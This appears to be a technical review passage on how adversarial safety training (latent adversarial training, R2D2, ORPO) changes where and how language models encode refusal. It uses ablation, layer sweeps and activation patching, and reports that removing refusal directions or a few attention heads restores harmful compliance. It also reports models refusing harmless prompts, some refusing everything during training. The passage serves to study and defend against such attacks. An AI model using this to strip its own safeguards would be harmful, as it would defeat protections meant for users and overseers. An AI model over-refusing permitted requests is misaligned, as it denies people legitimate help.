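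If refusal were entangled with general ability, removing it should also damage ordinary replies. Abu Shairah and colleagues make this argument about their models with longer refusals. None of these models remained fully coherent after ablation, and their general performance fell more than that of the released models. But ablation left most of their refusals in place, so some of the damage could come from deleting a vector that was useful for other things. In RepBend, repeated removal restored 58% of harmful answers and reduced conversation quality moderately, so there is little sign of entanglement in its hidden states.

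### What a changed mechanism looks like

Coalson and Hong tried to build a model that actually has several ways to refuse. In each of ten training rounds, they found a new direction that controls refusal, then trained the model to refuse with that direction and all the earlier ones removed.

In the finished Llama 3, removing all ten directions raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. Coalson and Hong also ran a control in which each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could still reuse older ones. Removing all ten directions from that model raised attack success to 97%. To check that the directions could cause refusal, they added them one at a time to harmless prompts. In the main model, three of the ten each cut compliance below 10%.

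Together, these tests are better evidence of a changed mechanism than a low attack success rate. The control is also relevant to ReFAT, which likewise removes only its current estimate of the refusal direction at each layer. A model trained that way might learn to refuse through a second direction and later return to the first. That would be consistent with how easily weight editing restored compliance in ReFAT.

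In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B against 64 shifts added to its hidden states, selected from a set of 512 to be as different from one another as possible. The model resisted the full set as well as a model trained on all 512 did. Variety seems to matter more than the number of shifts, though nobody tested these models with ablation.

The ten-direction test has an important weakness because it removes the same directions that the model was trained to refuse without. When Coalson and Hong computed new vectors from the finished Llama 3, the averaged vector had no success, but the optimized vector reached 17.0%. They did not repeat the estimation after removing the optimized vector. The last five of the ten training directions were also almost inactive on every kind of prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have pushed refusal into nonlinear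 operations, which a search for linear directions would not find.

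## Whether refusal moves to other layers or components

A model can also resist ablation because training has moved refusal to a different part of the network without making it stronger. The only published test of this for latent adversarial training (LAT) seems to be a comparison of layers in Llama 2, which found no such move. The clearest report of a move is for Mistral 7B during R2D2, a method that trains on attack prompts and does not perturb hidden states.

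### The layer sweep in Llama 2

Abbas and colleagues computed a refusal vector at each layer of their three Llama 2 models and ablated each one in the model it came from. The layer 14 vector was the most effective in all three models, which suggests that neither kind of perturbation moved refusal to other layers.

In the LAT model, ablating the vector from layer 2 or 3 made every reply invalid. With the vector from layer 4, where training had added the perturbations, about 7% of replies were refusals, 25% were invalid, and the other 68% were valid replies that did not refuse. Layer 14 had a higher refusal rate, 16.9%, so it is the most effective layer in this model only if we compare layers by their share of valid replies that did not refuse, and only if fewer than about 15% of the replies at layer 14 were invalid. The researchers don't report how many were invalid at that layer.

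A poor vector might explain the broken replies. Ablation uses only the vector's direction, so it removes the same part of the hidden state whether the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is tiny or large. Suppose the average difference at layer 2 is only (0.1, 0.4), and the second axis encodes something the model needs to write fluent text. Ablating that direction removes 94% of any signal along the second axis. In the researchers' plots of hidden states, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more at layer 2 in the LAT model, which fits this explanation. The perturbations enter after layer 2, but weight updates can change earlier layers too.

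Harmful and harmless prompts separated in much later layers in the LAT model than in the other two models. The plots are weak evidence that refusal forms later, because they skip from layer 8 to layer 20 and show only the two axes along which the prompts vary most. For example, if the prompts had variances of 9, 4 and 1 along three axes, the plot would leave out the third axis, and the groups could look mixed even if that axis separated them perfectly.

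Models can also separate harmful from harmless prompts without refusing either. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on hidden states and estimated how often a harmful prompt would score higher than a benign one. They estimated 91–94% for three base models without safety training and 95–98% for the chat models built from them. Separation in later layers after LAT therefore doesn't show that refusal itself moved.

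The sweep may also be limited by ablating only one layer at a time, since the paper describes the vectors as "generated and applied at corresponding layers". Later layers could then write the refusal signal again. Muhamed and colleagues call refusal localized if ablating any single layer in the important range removes nearly all of it, and distributed if ablating one layer removes only part. They group Llama 2 with models whose refusal is distributed or sparse. In such a model, the amount each layer contributes could change while the same layer still ranks first.

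Copying hidden states between models is a more direct test of relocation. Lee and colleagues did this with six chat models that had stopped refusing after further fine-tuning. Throughout the reply, they replaced the whole hidden state at one layer with the original model's and checked whether refusal returned. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying restored refusal at about layer 15 or later. They then repeated the fine-tuning with layers 0 to 17 frozen. The model still stopped refusing, but copying now restored refusal only from layer 27 or 28 onward. Copying at the frozen layers could have no effect because they were identical in both models, but the shift went about ten layers beyond them.

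The same test could compare the released Llama 2 with the LAT version on attack prompts that only the LAT version refuses. The earliest layer at which copying makes the released model refuse would show by which layer the LAT version has produced its extra refusals.

### Mistral 7B during R2D2

R2D2 keeps a pool of harmful prompts with attack text attached. At each step it optimizes some of that text further against the current model, then trains the model to refuse the resulting prompts. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

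In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Mistral 7B through 500 steps of this training. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on UltraChat, a general collection of conversations, so the comparison model did not receive supervised safety fine-tuning.

The table shows the R2D2 model at successive steps. The researchers generated the fixed attack prompts once and reused them at every step, but optimized the regenerated prompts against the model as it was at each step.

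| R2D2 model | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the best control direction | 23 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Success of fixed attacks | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| Success of regenerated attacks | 0% | not tested | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| Refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| Everyday prompts answered at least partly | 0% | not reported | 63.3% | 86.7% |

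At step 50 the model resisted every attack, but only by refusing everything, including every harmless prompt in both sets. As it began to answer harmless prompts, attacks began to work. At step 500, fixed attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time against the R2D2 model and 57.8% against the comparison model. The researchers didn't regenerate attacks for the comparison model, so we don't know how much of R2D2's advantage would remain if they had.

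### How Lan and colleagues chose a control direction

The move from layer 24 to layer 0 depends on how the researchers defined the best direction. They computed the difference in means at the last five token positions in selected layers, excluding the final 20% of the network. They then ablated each direction on safe prompts and rejected any that changed the model's output probabilities too much.

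They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and set a limit of 0.10. Suppose a model gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%. If ablation changes these to 75% and 25%, the KL divergence is 0.07, so the direction passes. If ablation changes them to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.12, so the direction fails.

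The researchers scored each remaining direction using two cosine similarities minus the KL divergence. The similarities measure how closely safe prompts resemble harmful ones after the direction is added, and how closely harmful prompts resemble safe ones after it is removed.

When a model refuses everything, this test tends to reject the directions it is meant to find. Such a model refuses safe prompts too, so removing a direction that controls refusal should change its replies to them and push the KL divergence above the limit. The directions that passed at layers 23 and 24 probably had little effect on refusal of safe prompts when ablated alone.

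The layer-0 direction is also a weaker candidate than the directions selected before it. The best score fell from 1.84 at step 100 to 1.13 at step 250, mostly because the similarity after adding the direction fell from about 0.97 to about 0.20. The rest of the score stayed near 0.9, but Lan and colleagues don't report the similarities for unmodified hidden states, so we can't tell how much of that 0.9 comes from the ablation. They also note that late-layer directions can still distinguish harmful from safe prompts after failing the KL limit. The selected direction may therefore have changed because removing a late direction began to disturb answers to safe prompts, rather than because refusal had left the late layers.

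The comparison model's best direction had already moved to an early layer by step 50, so the move does not require attack prompts. Both models trained on the same conversations, which may have caused the move, and R2D2's attack prompts may only have delayed it.

It also seems unlikely that the model decides to refuse at layer 0. A template token there has gone through at most one layer of attention, so it probably reflects little more than which words the request contains. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half (2026)* similarly describes the input layer as doing general early processing that is not specific to refusal.

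### Rank and rotation

Lan and colleagues argue that R2D2 moved refusal without spreading it over more dimensions, because the effective rank stayed near 1.24. Effective rank is 1 when all the vectors lie along one line, 2 when two directions account for equal shares of the total squared length, and about 1.22 when the shares are 95% and 5%.

This number isn't comparable with the Llama 2 spectrum because Abbas and colleagues decomposed one difference per pair of prompts, whereas each row in this matrix is an average difference for one layer and token position. Effective rank here measures how similar those averages are, so it can't show whether a model refuses different prompts in different ways.

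The effective rank could also fail to show a move between layers. Hidden states usually grow with depth, and the researchers did not scale the averages to equal length before the decomposition. If the difference has length 10 at layer 24 and length 1 at layer 0, and the two are perpendicular, the effective rank is only 1.06, so refusal could switch to an entirely new direction at layer 0 with little effect on the result.

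The researchers also measured rotation by comparing the three leading directions at step 500 with those from an early reference point in each run. The largest angle was 43° for R2D2 and 53° for the less robust comparison model, so more rotation does not imply more robustness. But the first direction accounts for at least 95% of the total, so the largest angle may come from the much less important second or third direction.

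### Removing the late-stage direction increases refusal

Ablating a refusal direction normally makes a model refuse less, but in the later R2D2 models, ablating the direction that Lan and colleagues selected made them refuse more. Lan and colleagues ablated that direction only at its own layer. In a second test, they ablated the three leading directions at that layer.

| Model | Removed | Success of fixed attacks | Refusals on XSTest |
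|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, step 250 | Nothing | 3.5% | 66.4% |
| | One direction | 0.3% | 76.4% |
| | Three directions | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2, step 500 | Nothing | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| | One direction | 0.3% | 36.4% |
| | Three directions | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| Comparison, step 500 | Nothing | 57.8% | 7.6% |
| | One direction | 56.6% | 7.2% |
| | Three directions | 48.8% | 10.0% |

Removing three directions at step 500 also raised refusals on everyday prompts from 13.3% to 61.7%. Lan and colleagues conclude that a few directions control both refusal and usefulness. Their results show that something at layer 0 affects refusal, but calling it a refusal direction would be misleading.

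The direction may help the model recognize ordinary requests, so removing it makes the model refuse by default. Alternatively, R2D2 may have taught the model to refuse strange-looking input, since its attack prompts contain long strings of optimized text. Deleting any part of the hidden state at layer 0 might then make every prompt look strange. The comparison model, which was never trained on attack prompts, hardly refused more after the same kind of ablation. Removing random directions at layer 0 would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report no such control.

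Removing one direction at step 500 cut attack success from 25.0% to 0.3%, while XSTest refusals rose by only 13.6 points, so the two changes may have separate causes. Optimized attack text depends on small details of how a model processes each token, so a slight change at the first layer could make it fail. Regenerating the attacks with the direction removed would test this.

The earlier, late-layer directions don't work as ordinary refusal directions either. At step 50, removing three of them stopped all refusals on XSTest, but replies to the everyday prompts were all empty or nonsensical, and attacks still never succeeded. To show that refusal moved, the researchers would need a direction at layer 24 that controls refusal early in training and one at layer 0 that later takes over that role. Their results show only that their test selected directions from different layers over training.

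### From attack prompts to perturbed hidden states

R2D2 is only a rough guide to what latent training does. It changes the text of prompts, so unlike LAT it trains only on hidden states that real prompts produce. Lan and colleagues also started from a base model, whereas the Llama 2 adapters were trained on a chat model that already refused harmful requests. Text and embedding perturbations can also have different effects on the same model. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, Mistral resisted ablation better after R2D2 than after embedding-space training.

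The best layer in Mistral changed between steps 100 and 250, which a sweep of only the finished model would have missed. Abbas and colleagues swept only finished models. Repeating their sweep at several points in training would show whether LAT moves refusal temporarily, or whether their result depends on when training stops.

The embedding-space method of Xhonneux and colleagues borrowed its combination of losses from R2D2, so it could, like R2D2, go through a phase of refusing everything. That phase would result from the losses rather than the type of perturbation.

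### Attention heads and MLPs

Even if refusal stays at the same layer, different network components may produce it. A network component is a part of the model that performs a computation, such as an MLP or an attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention block), whereas a singular component, like those in the Llama 2 spectrum, is a direction in the space of hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, and many heads and MLPs can write along the same direction.

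We can't tell from the large second singular component in the LAT version of Llama 2 which heads or MLPs produce refusal, because different contributions can add up to the same signal. Suppose an attention head contributes 4 to the refusal signal and an MLP contributes 3. If training changes these contributions to 1 and 6, the total is still 7. The refusal vector, the spectrum and the effect of ablation can all stay the same, although the MLP now produces most of the signal.

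Activation patching can test whether refusal moves to other layers or components. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used it in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* to compare three training methods, none of which perturbs hidden states. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on replies that first reason about safety, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO used 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails alone, so its results may differ partly because of the data.

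To patch a component, the researchers ran the model on a harmful prompt but replaced that component's output with its output on a harmless prompt. They scored how strongly the model preferred a refusing word to a compliant one, and expressed the change as a share of the gap between the two prompts:

effect = (patched score − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

If the score is 4 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one, a patch that lowers the harmful prompt's score to 1 has an effect of (1 − 4)/(−2 − 4) = 0.5. The component promotes refusal if its effect is positive and suppresses it if the effect is negative.

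| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One head in layer 30 (−0.33) dominates | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) dominates | Effects spread over MLPs |
| Gemma 2 9B | All tested components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) is strongest | All tested components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3 8B | MLPs in the top layers support refusal | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) works against refusal | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) is strongest |

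The training method can therefore change which components matter, but this also depends on the underlying model, since MLPs dominated in Qwen under all three methods. The Llama results also show that training methods can look similar when compared by refusal direction but different when compared by component. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning training, but the components with the largest effects differed.

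Some of these differences may come from the measurement. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma was fairly unstable for supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39. The Gemma and Qwen models trained on reasoning also write out their reasoning before they refuse, so the timing of refusal differs as well as the components. If a model leans toward refusing harmless prompts, the gap in the formula shrinks and every effect looks larger. This might contribute to the uniformly high values in Gemma, which refused 36.0% of XSTest prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after ORPO, and 0.8% after reasoning training.

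The results also show that the most important layer depends on the test. In the Gemma model trained on reasoning, the refusal vector was largest relative to the hidden states at layers 22 to 26, but patching had its largest effects at layers 27, 28, 37, 39 and 40. Adding the refusal vector at layers 22 to 26 reduced attack success by 18.8 points, compared with 5.8 points at the layers that patching identified. Similarly, ablation works best at layer 14 in Llama 2, but patching might identify other layers.

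No one seems to have published a test of heads and MLPs in a LAT model. A simple first step would be to measure how much each one adds along the refusal direction in the released Llama 2 and in the LAT version. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads (2025)* ranks heads this way and finds that disabling a few of the top-ranked ones is enough to bypass refusal. If LAT moved refusal between components, the rankings in the two models should differ. Patching the components whose rank changed most would show whether the difference affects refusal.
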